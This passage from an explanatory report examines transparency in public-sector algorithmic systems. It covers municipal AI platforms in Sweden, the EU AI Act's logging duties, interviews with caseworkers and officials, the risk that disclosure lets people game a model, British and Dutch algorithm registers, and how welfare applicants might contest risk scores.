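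It happened again within a year, when Sundsvall and neighbouring Ånge left Intric in September 2025 and continued with their own version, Eneo. Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo* (2025) gives as one reason that a single company controlled the code and intended to keep parts of it closed, so other companies couldn't compete on equal terms. The other is that Inoo Labs had renamed itself Intric AB, which tied the shared platform to one business. This is the municipality's own account, and it seems to conflict with the statement on the same page that Intric's code was released in full that spring.

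Open source let the municipalities leave without starting again, although it hadn't prevented the dispute. They released Eneo under the AGPLv3 licence, which requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share the modified code with its users. Public bodies that use or are interested in Eneo can join a user association that excludes suppliers. Sundsvall and Ånge now use the platform in areas including social care, schools and an electricity grid company, according to Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo*.

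Intric has also grown. According to Intric's *News*, the company raised €3.8 million in February 2026, won a contract with the Swedish Government Offices in July and announced a German district as a customer in October. Many public bodies evidently want such a platform and don't insist on running it themselves.

It is less clear what became of the decision record. Eneo's *Security Policy* lists interactions with AI models among the events the platform logs, and promises an "audit trail" for AI decisions. But the sample entry records a login, with the time, user and IP address. It includes the date that the original record lacked, but none of the eight fields. Sundsvall does not appear to have published a common standard for such records or introduced the downloads for residents that it proposed in 2023.

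### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These logs must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-keeping*).

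The appliedAI Institute points out that the EU AI Act doesn't generally specify which data to record. But logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*.

Sundsvall's eight fields would be a good start for a high-risk system built on a language model. An investigator could use them to find the inputs that led to a harmful answer. A provider monitoring the system would also need dates, for example to notice that wrong answers had risen from 2% to 9% in the week after a model changed.

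These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own EU safety rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported both dates when negotiators agreed on them in May.

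A chatbot that gives a preschool's opening hours almost certainly isn't high-risk, so Sundsvall could lawfully run it without such logs. A system that decided which children got a place at the preschool probably would be high-risk. Sphere Partners, a technology consultancy, says organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate most complaints, but if a family challenged a refusal a year later, the municipality might already have deleted the logs.

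## What public-sector practitioners say they need to know

An investigator can use a log to see what a system did, but a caseworker who has just received a risk score must decide what to do next, and may later have to defend that decision to a family, a manager or a court. Researchers have interviewed such officials, and the people who build and buy AI for them, about how they work with these systems, and most of the information the interviewees ask for isn't in the source code.

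### Transparency for colleagues

For an early study, *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity* (2017), Veale interviewed 27 people in five OECD countries in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors. Their projects, none of which was in the United States, covered areas such as child protection, policing, tax and prisons. Veale found participants through news databases, freedom-of-information requests and personal contacts, and took notes instead of recording because the subject was sensitive.

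Several practitioners wanted transparency so that their own colleagues would trust the tools. Analysts at two tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose simpler models, because staff accepted a system more readily if someone could explain its logic. A contractor who scored gang members' risk of knife crime for a police force cut the number of variables from 18,000 to 8. The contractor and the force had already agreed on a target accuracy of about 75%, so there was no pressure to add variables for a slightly better score. The contractor also built versions with and without sensitive variables and let the police decide whether the gain in accuracy justified using them.

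Others wanted transparency because it improved decisions. In a national project that predicted where crimes would happen, local intelligence officers checked the maps before anyone planned patrols. An officer might know, for example, that a building with a high predicted risk of burglary had just had all its locks changed. The software was easy to share with other precincts, but the checking was harder to copy, and some precincts gave the job to unqualified people.

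### How meaning gets lost

*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) looks at how developers, managers and the eventual users of a system talk to one another. The researchers interviewed three developers, five managers and three advisers in the Netherlands for about an hour each. Ten worked on social security and one on education. The researchers labelled the transcripts by role, task and problem, and counted how often each label appeared.

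Developers came up 189 times, and the people affected by the systems, mostly citizens, only 22 times. These counts are a crude measure, because a complaint that citizens were absent also counts as a mention of citizens. The participants' examples are more informative. One adviser said that policy-makers couldn't tell whether "true positive", the developers' term for a correctly flagged case, meant that a person had committed fraud or had merely failed to fill in a form properly.

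This confusion can change how officials treat people. Suppose a model flags 100 benefit recipients and inspectors find that 60 of them received too much money. The developer correctly reports 60 true positives, because the model predicts overpayments. If 50 of those people made honest mistakes, a manager who thinks "true positive" means fraud will overestimate the number of fraudsters sixfold. A caseworker who hears that figure may then treat the next flagged person as a suspect.

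Information gets lost in the other direction too. One developer said the team didn't monitor what municipalities did with its results. A manager without a technical background relied on the developers to say when a model's errors and biases were acceptable, and called this "a bit of a grey area". Developers therefore ended up making policy decisions, such as how many innocent people to flag for each case found, without knowing what would happen to those people.

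The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) describes the same problem from the caseworkers' side. Between May and September 2020, the British institute's researchers interviewed staff, observed their work online and read internal documents in the London borough of Barking and Dagenham. The council was introducing OneView, a Xantura system that combined records on housing, benefits, schools and social care. OneView summarised families' cases for social workers and sent alerts about people it predicted would soon be in trouble.

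Almost all the interviewees said they didn't know how OneView defined its risk factors, which included "undesirable behaviour". Social workers were preparing to close one family's case when an alert predicted that it would become a child protection case within six months. A worker read the summary to find out why, but could tell only that the machine was "picking up something". Staff wanted to know what the risk factors meant, where the data came from and how recent it was, rather than the technical details of the algorithm.

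The council also used OneView to find residents who needed help during the COVID-19 pandemic. This tool counted each person's risk factors, such as old age or debt, and listed the people with the most first. Staff understood it, could tell residents why they were calling, and found it useful. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes this partly to the visible risk factors and the tool's narrow purpose.

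The comparison supports the case for transparency, but it can't show how much difference transparency made, because offering help to vulnerable people in a pandemic is easier and less contentious than predicting harm to a child. If better explanations had revealed that the child protection alerts rested on poor evidence, social workers might also have trusted the alerts less. The council says it has changed its approach since 2020 and bought the platform again on a different basis.

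### What managers and buyers can't find out

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) studied the people who decide whether an agency adopts a tool. Three of the 19 American agencies they identified as suitable took part. The 16 participants were six agency leaders, six people who developed or analysed tools, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. In 90-minute sessions, participants talked about past decisions and then listed what they thought should guide future ones.

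In one city, a council member noticed that a tool that rated the condition of roads was directing investment to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The city asked the supplier to explain, and the supplier refused because the information was proprietary. Veale's interviewees hadn't raised trade secrecy as a problem, probably because many of their agencies had built their own systems or paid consultants and kept the rights.

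The city's staff also lacked basic information about where their departments were using AI, because suppliers had added AI features to older software through routine updates without telling anyone. One of the city's projects was to find out. Parker (2024), in *AI in the public sector*, describes a similar problem in Britain, where officials have learned of other departments' AI trials only by chance, in meetings, so they can't easily learn from one another's mistakes.

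Managers didn't always know what their staff were worried about. Several believed that frontline workers distrusted AI because they misunderstood it or feared for their jobs. One frontline worker raised a more practical concern, that a tool is only as good as its data and somebody has to enter those data consistently. This worker resented hearing that staff only had to "push a button". Another said that colleagues in a pilot had run the tool without really evaluating it. They may have been short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or afraid of insulting them.

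### Five kinds of usable knowledge

None of these studies draws up a common list of what practitioners need, but most of the requests fall under five headings:

| What staff need to know | A question they might ask | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool is for | Does the score predict fraud or any overpayment? | Documents, and conversation with the developers |
| When it fails | How often is an alert wrong, and for which people? | Testing, preferably on local cases |
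| What data it rests on | Which records does it use, and how old are they? | Documents, the data themselves, and conversation with whoever collected them |
| How to override it | May I ignore the score, and what must I record if I do? | Written rules and training |
| Who answers for it | Who will explain this score in court or correct a mistake? | Contracts and a named official |

**What the tool is for.** The training code usually shows what a model predicts, but not whether that is the right thing to predict. Even developers can be unsure. For *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), Mozilla surveyed 52 people who build AI and interviewed seven more, in government and other sectors. Of the 24 who answered a question about what their system optimised, 92% said they understood it. But only 68% of the 25 who answered the next question thought it matched the system's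 stated goal. Frontline staff in the American study wanted to help choose what a model predicts, which would be a good time to discover such a mismatch.

**When it fails.** The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an 18-month project in which What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, built prediction models with four English local authorities. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and were wrong about six in ten of the children they flagged. For every 100 children at risk, such a model would correctly flag 20, miss 80, and wrongly flag about 30 others. A social worker who knew this would treat an alert as a reason to look at the file again, and would not assume a child was safe because there was no alert. The researchers could calculate these rates only by comparing predictions with what later happened. Xantura's system may have done better or worse,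 and companies that sell such tools replied that theirs use more sources of data.

Users need to know what data a model is based on, and they need people who know how the data came about to explain any problems. A police modeller told Veale about a region that had few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, somebody there looked into cases at car washes, and the model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. Reading the model's code would not have revealed the problem, which was where the police had looked. Poor data are also common. *Local government data is not AI ready by default new report warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that a study of ten British local authorities by the Open Data Institute and the technology company Nortal found most of their datasets unfit for use by algorithms.

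**When to override the tool.** One police department in Veale's study asked its ethics committee how officers should use a ranked list of people or places, and the committee said to work down it in order. The department also told officers that their professional judgement always came first. An officer who thinks the fifth name matters more than the first can't follow both instructions, so the department would need to say when officers may depart from the list. A modeller in a national justice ministry worried that staff would use a tool only when it agreed with their intuition, in which case it would hardly change any decisions. Telling staff that "the decision is yours" doesn't solve either problem. They also need to know the tool's typical mistakes, so that they can recognise cases in which they probably know better.

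A frontline worker in the American study helped test a tool for deciding whether children in care could go home. The worker expected parents' lawyers to cite a reassuring score in court even when there was violence in the home. In Barking and Dagenham, a worker didn't know whether a report about a family could include information from OneView, since the family would ask what OneView was. Neither problem has a technical solution, so before a tool goes into use, the agency has to decide who will explain a score to a judge or a family and what staff may say about it.

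The table's last column leaves out code and weights because caseworkers can do little with them. Someone in the agency may still need them, or at least the ability to run the model freely, to produce test results that caseworkers can use. Barking and Dagenham's own data team was supposed to translate Xantura's explanations for social workers, but it couldn't always get technical information from the company, including how Xantura checked for bias.

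### Whether people would game the system

Many officials fear that people will exploit whatever an agency reveals. A tax official told Veale that publishing a model's weights might make it less useful, although the agency was willing to name the sectors and sizes of business that interested it. But most of the concerns Veale heard were hypothetical. British and Dutch prison services had already published the weights of models that predict reoffending.

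Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold:

1. The model measures what it is supposed to measure imperfectly enough to leave room for cheating.
2. The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves their score without making them any more deserving of a good one.

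The prison models probably mostly fail the second condition, because prisoners can't change their age or past convictions. A tax model could meet all four. Suppose it flags businesses that claim more than 8% of their turnover as travel costs. An owner who knew the threshold could relabel some false travel claims as office costs, at almost no expense, and still evade the same amount of tax.

The agency could keep the threshold secret and publish the model's error rates instead. If the model wrongly flags 12% of honest small businesses but only 4% of honest large ones, the public can see that small businesses bear more of the burden. A dishonest owner still doesn't know which costs to relabel. Cofone and Strandburg call this differentiated disclosure, meaning that an agency gives different audiences different information. For the tax model, it might look like this:

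| Audience | What the agency could disclose |
|---|---|
| The public | What the model predicts, where its data come from, and its error rates for different groups |
| Independent auditors or a regulator | Code, weights, thresholds and test data, under a duty of confidentiality |
| A court | Whatever the case requires, if necessary under an order that keeps it from the public |

Disclosure can also happen in stages. An agency would first publish error rates, and if they differed widely between groups, it would have to justify the gap or reveal more. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests another arrangement, in which researchers and civil society groups examine a system in a secure environment, as they already do with sensitive official statistics.

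This is a good answer to officials who say that the risk of gaming requires complete secrecy, but calculating the error rates may be difficult. A tax agency that inspects only flagged businesses can count how many of them were honest, but not how many cheats the model missed or what share of all honest businesses it flagged. To find out, the agency would have to inspect some businesses at random, as Cnaf did with its 12,000 files. Publishing a high miss rate could also encourage cheats, even if it didn't tell them how to avoid detection. That risk seems worth accepting, since the public has a strong interest in knowing that an expensive tool misses most fraud.

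Some of Veale's interviewees worried about gaming by an agency's own staff, against which differentiated disclosure is less helpful. One tax official told auditors what the model was looking for, such as businesses likely to go bankrupt within six months, but not which indicators had raised a particular business's score. The official feared that auditors would let the indicators guide their investigations. Their findings would then be used to train the next version of the model, which could become better at finding the same things and worse at finding anything else. But the same official valued transparency when the agency had to explain a decision to a taxpayer or a tribunal, which is hard for an auditor who doesn't know the reasons for a score.

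An agency could reduce this conflict by showing auditors the indicators only after they have recorded their own first assessment. It could also choose some inspections at random, without using the model, and train later versions of the model partly on the results.

### Where practitioners disagree

People who introduce a tool and people who have to use it often disagree about how much to explain. Several people introducing OneView thought that detailed information about the model would be wasted on colleagues who lacked the knowledge to criticise it, but a colleague told the researchers, "It's not that I don't trust, but we always need to know why." Both have a point, because most social workers couldn't assess a statistical model but could easily spot an outdated record or a badly defined risk factor.

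Some disagreements are about whether a tool should exist. A director at one American agency blocked a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment after considering how it would have treated the director's own family. The development team's manager thought this was a misunderstanding, because the tool would probably have rated the family as very low risk. More information about the score might have settled that point, but it wouldn't have resolved the objection of a researcher in the same study, who said that agencies tend to predict the outcomes that interest them instead of those that matter to the people they serve.

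Participants in the American study also disagreed about lawyers. Some wanted legal advice early in a project, while one leader avoided lawyers, saying they considered "only the risks and not the benefits". The leader may have been right about some lawyers, but an agency that avoids legal advice may not learn about the risks until it is sued.

Opinions about involving the public also varied. Some American officials wanted to hold meetings in the evening and pay residents to take part. A Dutch manager complained to Dankloff and colleagues that it was hard to get a citizens' council "out of anger mode", and another participant described citizens' opposition to a model as "a general no to technology". Amsterdam's Participation Council raised specific objections to Smart Check, which is a reason to be cautious about such descriptions.

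### How far the findings apply

These studies are good at revealing problems but can't show how common they are. If four of 16 randomly chosen officials reported a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. None of the samples was random, so the three American agencies that agreed to take part may be more open than the 16 that didn't. That study's findings about frontline staff also come from only four people. Dankloff and colleagues warn against assuming that what happens in one setting will happen in another.

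The fieldwork is also getting old. Veale's interviews and the research in Barking and Dagenham predate the spread of chatbots through government. More recent interviews, including those by Kuehnert and colleagues about FactSheets and those with Sundsvall's staff, cover systems built on language models but concentrate on suppliers and project teams. Much less is known about what a caseworker needs in order to judge a letter or case summary that a language model has drafted.

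*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies, selected from 1,301 documents, of how public bodies put principles such as fairness and transparency into practice. It compares what each measure was meant to do, where an organisation tried it and what happened. When staff couldn't interpret the information they received, transparency measures tended to make them rely too much on a system or treat the measure as a formality. Training sometimes had the same effect.

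The review doesn't independently confirm the earlier interviews, because it includes later versions of both Veale's and Dankloff's studies. Nine of its 21 studies are from Scandinavia. The reviewers often had to infer why a measure had succeeded or failed, and they present their explanations as plausible rather than proven.

An agency can test the main finding on its own staff. It could give 40 caseworkers the same 20 closed cases, five with wrong scores, and show half the caseworkers an explanation of each score. If that half caught no more of the wrong scores than the other half, the agency would know it needed better explanations, even if its staff liked the ones they had.

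## Public registers and information that affected people can act on

People scored by a government system may not know that it exists. An **algorithm register**, a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses with standard information on each, should at least tell them that it does. Britain and the Netherlands each have a register, but both have had more difficulty getting agencies to fill in the form than designing it.

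### What British agencies have to list

The British register consists of forms that agencies complete under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The scheme began as voluntary, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The details are in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

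An agency has to publish an entry for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. Scoring or sorting cases counts as significant influence, so an agency can't leave out a tool merely because an official makes the final decision. Models that only inform general policy usually don't need an entry, and neither does software for internal office work. The use matters more than the technology:

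| Technology | Needs an entry | Doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Reading paper application forms for a public service | Digitising old documents for an archive |
| Chatbot | Answering the public on a website | Answering staff's IT questions |
| Language model | Summarising the public's replies to a consultation | Summarising civil servants' meetings |
| Statistical model | Scoring a person's priority for a service | Forecasting total demand for a service |
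| Face recognition | Checking a passport applicant's photo | Unlocking an employee's phone |

Reading application forms is in the middle column because software that struggles with some people's handwriting could affect whose applications succeed.

Agencies must publish an entry once a tool reaches the pilot stage. They may do so earlier, but most people will hear about a tool only after its designers have made the main choices. When an agency stops using a tool, it must mark the entry as retired.

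The duty covers ministries and other central bodies that serve the public, such as HM Land Registry. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part. Barking and Dagenham council would therefore not have to list OneView, even though a prediction about a child matters more to a family than most ministries' uses of chatbots.

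The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021) is a spreadsheet in which each organisation describes its own tool. The organisation emails the completed spreadsheet to a central team, which publishes it. The first tier is a single sheet in plain language for the general public. The second tier has eight more sheets for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies, with questions such as which datasets the developers used for training and which for testing.

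*How is AI being used in UK government?*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the summary of the Department for Work and Pensions' entry for a pension calculator. The calculator estimates a person's retirement income and helps them plan how much to save. The summary is easy to understand, but someone deciding whether to save more also needs to know what assumed rate of investment growth the calculator uses. Over 15 years, £10,000 becomes about £20,800 at 5% a year and about £15,600 at 3%. The assumed rate would belong in the second tier, among the sheets for specialists.

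Officials must decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the entry under the Freedom of Information Act. If they would release all of it, they publish it in full. If they would redact some parts, for instance because the details would help people game the tool, they describe those parts more vaguely or mark them as exempt and give a reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The government expects this last case to be unusual, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

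Agencies can also withhold commercially sensitive information, but the government warns them not to apply this exemption too broadly. It wants them to tell suppliers in the call for tenders what will have to be disclosed.

### How complete the registers are

In May 2025 the British register had 59 entries, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Only six came from the two and a half years before that. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers' backing didn't mean teams would submit their entries straight away.

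*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 entries by April 2026. Some are for consequential systems. One UK government list includes a Home Office tool that routes visit applications by complexity and a Foreign Office tool that sorts written requests for consular help.

The government had also met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, entries for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March that year. The target did not cover tools identified later, and it excluded arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many of the services people deal with, including prisons and probation. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

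In March 2026, the Government Digital Service also evaluated how well the entries increase public understanding and trust. It analysed the entries, which could show how clear they are but not whether anyone affected by a tool has read an entry.

The Dutch register puts high-risk AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them, in category A, other "impactful" algorithms in category B, and those that an agency lists for some other reason in category C. No general law requires an agency to publish an entry. The responsible ministry "encourages" publication, and the Dutch government is examining whether to strengthen the duty of transparency in administrative law. Parliament has asked specifically for entries on algorithms that select people or cases by risk.

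In August 2025 the Dutch government (2025) told the senate that the number of entries was rising quickly but that more progress was needed. Central government bodies had agreed to list at least their category A systems by the end of that year.

According to a letter from the Dutch government, the tax authority had no algorithms in category A and 84 in category B, so it could have met this deadline without publishing anything. Even so, it had dealt with 39 of the 84, grouping some together, and published 35 entries. The office that pays childcare benefits, the subject of the earlier scandal, did not plan to list its algorithms until 2026.

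Other ministries were at very different stages. The education ministry had found no high-risk systems either, and the Dutch government gave 1 July 2026 as its date for listing the impactful ones. By the Dutch government's count, the economic affairs ministry had registered two systems in category A, ten in B and nine in C. The Dutch Ministry of Climate and Green Growth (2025) had no entries in June 2025. The Dutch government scheduled audit studies of the register for the second quarter of 2026.

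Unlike the British total, these letters let readers work out how much is missing. The tax authority has 84 impactful algorithms, so a reader can calculate that 45 were still waiting. Readers can't tell what share of British tools the 125 entries cover without a count of the tools that should be listed.

The AI Act provides for a third register, an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers will have to register these systems, and so will public bodies that use them, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a non-public section. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, people can't rely on the database as a full list before December 2027. Even then it may omit many systems, since the Dutch tax authority, for example, would have nothing to register by its own classification.

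### Where information gets lost

In July 2026 mySociety, a British charity that builds tools for holding public bodies to account, brought together academics, lawyers, journalists, technologists and policy specialists to discuss how to scrutinise government AI. Its account of the meeting, *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, describes a disagreement about whether information is missing or just hard to find.

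In Australia, government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

The roundtable's most useful result is a list of six places where information can get lost. Some of the examples below come from elsewhere:

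| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Public bodies never collect the information | Staff's informal use of chatbots for drafting or research |
| They collect it but don't publish it | Algorithms that the Dutch tax authority had counted but not yet listed |
| A supplier holds it | The American road-rating tool whose supplier refused to explain it to the city |
| It is public but scattered or hard to find | Australian agencies' statements about AI |
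| It lacks the context that readers need | A claim that a system is "98% accurate" |
| Nobody has a way to gather and use evidence of its effects | Problems that each charity sees only once |

Demanding "more data" addresses only some of these problems. A law requiring agencies to publish everything they have would fix the second problem but do nothing about the first, and the third needs better contracts.

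The participants also worried that agencies could escape scrutiny by arguing about what counts as AI. One example was a tool that transcribes social workers' conversations. It looks like office software, but the transcript may later influence a decision about a child. The tool could mishear one word and record that a mother "does" leave her son alone at night when she said "doesn't". The British rules exempt civil servants' own use of tools such as Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, which is reasonable for a budget meeting but would be a bad precedent for social work.

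"Evaluation washing", a phrase from a discussion of testing, means using the language of evaluation to make a system look legitimate without answering the questions that matter. A figure of 98% leaves the same questions open as the chatbot supplier's 90%. In a service that handles 50,000 claims a year, the other 2% is 1,000 claims. A tool may also do well in a controlled test but badly in an office where staff are too overstretched to question it.

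Participants agreed less about how much anyone needs to know about how a system works. Some wanted to concentrate on what happens to people. Others pointed out that lawyers and researchers sometimes need technical information to establish why an error occurred and who is responsible. These positions are compatible, because evidence of harm usually comes first and people can use it to decide which technical questions to ask.

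That evidence often reaches small organisations in pieces. In the domestic violence sector, 20 charities each reported one instance of a new problem. Each might have thought its own case was a fluke, but together they could see a pattern and a possible solution. Something similar could work for AI if advice centres knew what to look for and had technical specialists to call.

mySociety ends with four requests: structured data on the systems public bodies develop and use, information early enough to influence decisions, evaluations of real outcomes, and practical ways to use the evidence to challenge both single decisions and wider harm. The British register, if agencies used it fully, would go a long way towards the first. It does little for the second, since the duty to publish begins at the pilot stage. These are the views of people who already work on the subject, and the account of the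 meeting doesn't attempt to measure how often each problem occurs.

### What one entry offers an applicant

The Dutch register's entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, is a useful example because so much else about the system is public. Suppose a woman applied for welfare during the 2023 pilot. Investigators demanded her bank records and visited her home without warning, but they found nothing wrong and she got her benefits. Two years later, she finds the entry.

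She can learn from it that the city no longer uses the model, and that an employee had to check each flagged application before anyone investigated it. She can then ask whether the model flagged her and what the employee wrote down before passing on her file. Under EU data protection law, she can also request the personal data the city still holds about her.

Amsterdam's public register entry still has the city's earlier claims for the model but omits the pilot's results, which showed that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. A woman who suspected unfair treatment would probably be reassured by reading it. A public register can't include her own file, but the city could have added the pilot's finding. The entry is close to evaluation washing, even though Amsterdam tested its model far more thoroughly than most public bodies do.

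Murray-Rust and colleagues describe transparency as meaningful when it relates to people's lived experience, is actionable, and is technically possible to produce. They give as much attention to the person receiving information as to the information itself, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' four criteria mainly concern the information.

Smart Check does well on the last of these. Murray-Rust and colleagues give several reasons why an organisation may be unable to produce information. It may be technically impossible, as when someone asks exactly which parameters led a language model to choose a word. Privacy law or a supplier's secrecy may prevent it, or the organisation may lack the skills. None of these obstacles prevented Amsterdam from adding the pilot's totals to the entry. The city could also have given each applicant a breakdown of their score, because the model worked largely by adding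 up separate contributions.

The entry has less to do with what the woman experienced. She remembers a stranger at her door and might never connect that visit with an entry whose English title is "Researchworthiness".

Committed groups could get more out of the Smart Check entry. A campaign group could compare it with the figures that journalists published and press the city to correct the entry. Murray-Rust and colleagues make the same point about freedom-of-information requests, which are opaque to many individuals but useful to committed groups of citizens.

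The entry is weakest at giving people information they can act on. In this account, information is actionable if a formal rule can force the organisation to change, if disclosure damages its reputation, or if people can go elsewhere, correct how the system interprets them or help redesign the service. Welfare applicants can't go elsewhere. They can appeal if the city refuses them benefits, but that hardly helps the people whom the model wrongly flagged. The investigation itself harmed them, and most of them presumably had sound applications and got their money, so they had no refusal to appeal.

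### Contesting a score

The woman could have contested the investigation itself if the city had told her about it at the time. Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer information in real time because a delay makes it harder for people to respond and may let the damage continue.

Suppose the city had written to her that the model scored her application at 0.58, above the threshold of 0.56, mainly because she had five past addresses. (All details except the threshold are invented.) She could have replied that two of the five were the same hostel, which the city had recorded twice. With four addresses, her score would have fallen to 0.53, and the model would no longer have flagged her.

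She might also argue that having moved often shouldn't count against anybody, and correcting her file wouldn't settle that. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on a distinction between an explanation, a factual account of how a decision came about, and a justification, the reasons why it was right. She needs only an explanation to challenge the duplicated hostel, but to dispute whether addresses should count at all, she needs a justification and somebody with the power to change the model.

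People don't always need an explanation to contest a decision. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Walmsley (2021), who argues that contestability is a workable alternative where transparency is hard to achieve. If an investigator concluded that the woman had hidden income, she could disprove it with her bank statements without knowing anything about the model. This works best for errors that a person can see in her own case, and a bias against women usually isn't visible in a single case.

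Participatory design projects usually look for agreement between designers and the public, whereas Murray-Rust and colleagues describe contestation as a structured dispute, based on a political theory in which conflict is permanent and can be productive. Amsterdam's Participation Council had plenty of opportunity to participate but little to contest the system, since it got some variables removed but couldn't stop the project.

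Murray-Rust and colleagues built this conceptual account from earlier research and call their idea of lived transparency preliminary. They didn't test it with residents, and they give no measure of how much a person must be able to do before information counts as actionable. They say the answers depend on the situation, which is true but means a city and its critics could apply the same three qualities to the same entry and disagree.

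### Whose needs current practice serves

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy between October 2025 and April 2026. Among end-users, 28% said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The survey concerned generative AI tools such as chatbots, not welfare models.

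The survey also covered 13 features, such as source citations, independent audits and plain-language explanations. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5 and said whether it was available in an AI tool they used. The researchers put both answers on a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted one from the other:

importance = (average rating − 1) / 4 × 100

availability = "yes" answers / ("yes" + "no" answers) × 100

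gap = importance − availability

Information about privacy shows how this works. The importance figures below follow from the other two rows:

| Information about privacy | End-users | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | About 91 | About 87 |
| Availability | 66% | 80% |
| Gap | 25 | 7 |

Both groups care about privacy almost equally, so most of the difference comes from availability. The pattern is similar across the 13 features, with the gap averaging about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders (the paper gives two slightly different sets of averages). For confidence indicators, which estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, the gap was 55 points for end-users and around 30 for the other groups.

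Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, because builders have the most influence over which information gets published and in what form. Consistent with this reading, they found that only 29% of end-users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's tests and risks, compared with 73% of builders. But participants answered about whichever tool they used, and builders may use tools that come with more information.

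The measure is rough because it subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating, and these are different kinds of quantity. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5 and 75% said they had it, the gap would be zero, even though a quarter of them lacked something they considered important.

The calculation also excludes "don't know" answers. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 participants couldn't say whether any were available. If 140 of the other 279 had answered yes, availability would be 50%, but only 35% of all participants would have known of an audit. The 35% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to use the information, so the published gaps may be too small.

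The samples weren't random. The researchers recruited end-users and builders mainly through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and found most of the policymakers through personal contacts. Only 12 participants came from the poorest group of countries. Even if the samples had been random, the true figure for policymakers could plausibly be from 36% to 62%, so the survey can't show that builders are better served than policymakers. The difference between builders and end-users is much too large to be due to chance.

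The information people want also depends on what they are doing. In a low-stakes example, 12% of end-users put information about a tool's limits among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 44% when the example was a health question. A register with one standard form can't adapt to each task, but an agency could at least include a tool's limits in the plain-language summary when the tool affects health, income or family life.

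In a focus group, end-users also asked who would hold companies responsible for what they did with people's data. None of the 13 features directly addresses this question, although recourse mechanisms, such as a way to complain, come closest.

### When more information makes people worse at finding errors

People who get the information they want may still not use it well. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. All participants saw facts about each flat, such as the number of bathrooms, and the same predictions from the model, but only some saw how much weight the model gave each fact.

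Participants who saw the workings of a model with few variables were better at predicting what it would do. But those who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. For example, a model that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will overprice a tiny one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. A person busy following the arithmetic may miss this error, though it can be easy to see when thinking about the flat itself, where a third bathroom would add little value.

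Technical training doesn't necessarily help. Smith and colleagues describe a study of data scientists who used popular tools for explaining models. The tools' charts often gave them a false sense of security, and they over-trusted and misused the tools. A newer study by West and colleagues (2025), also cited by Murray-Rust and colleagues, points to a different problem. People who had direct contact with real AI models reacted with negative emotions and changed their behaviour in the long term.

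The flat-price experiments tested people who were judging one case at a time while looking at the model's workings. The results are more relevant to the letter an applicant receives than to a register, where a researcher can spend a week on an entry, and they don't show that agencies should publish less in a register. Smart Check used 15 facts. The woman would probably find the duplicated hostel sooner in a letter that named the two or three facts that had raised her score the most, and told her how to get the rest, than in one that listed the contribution of all 15.
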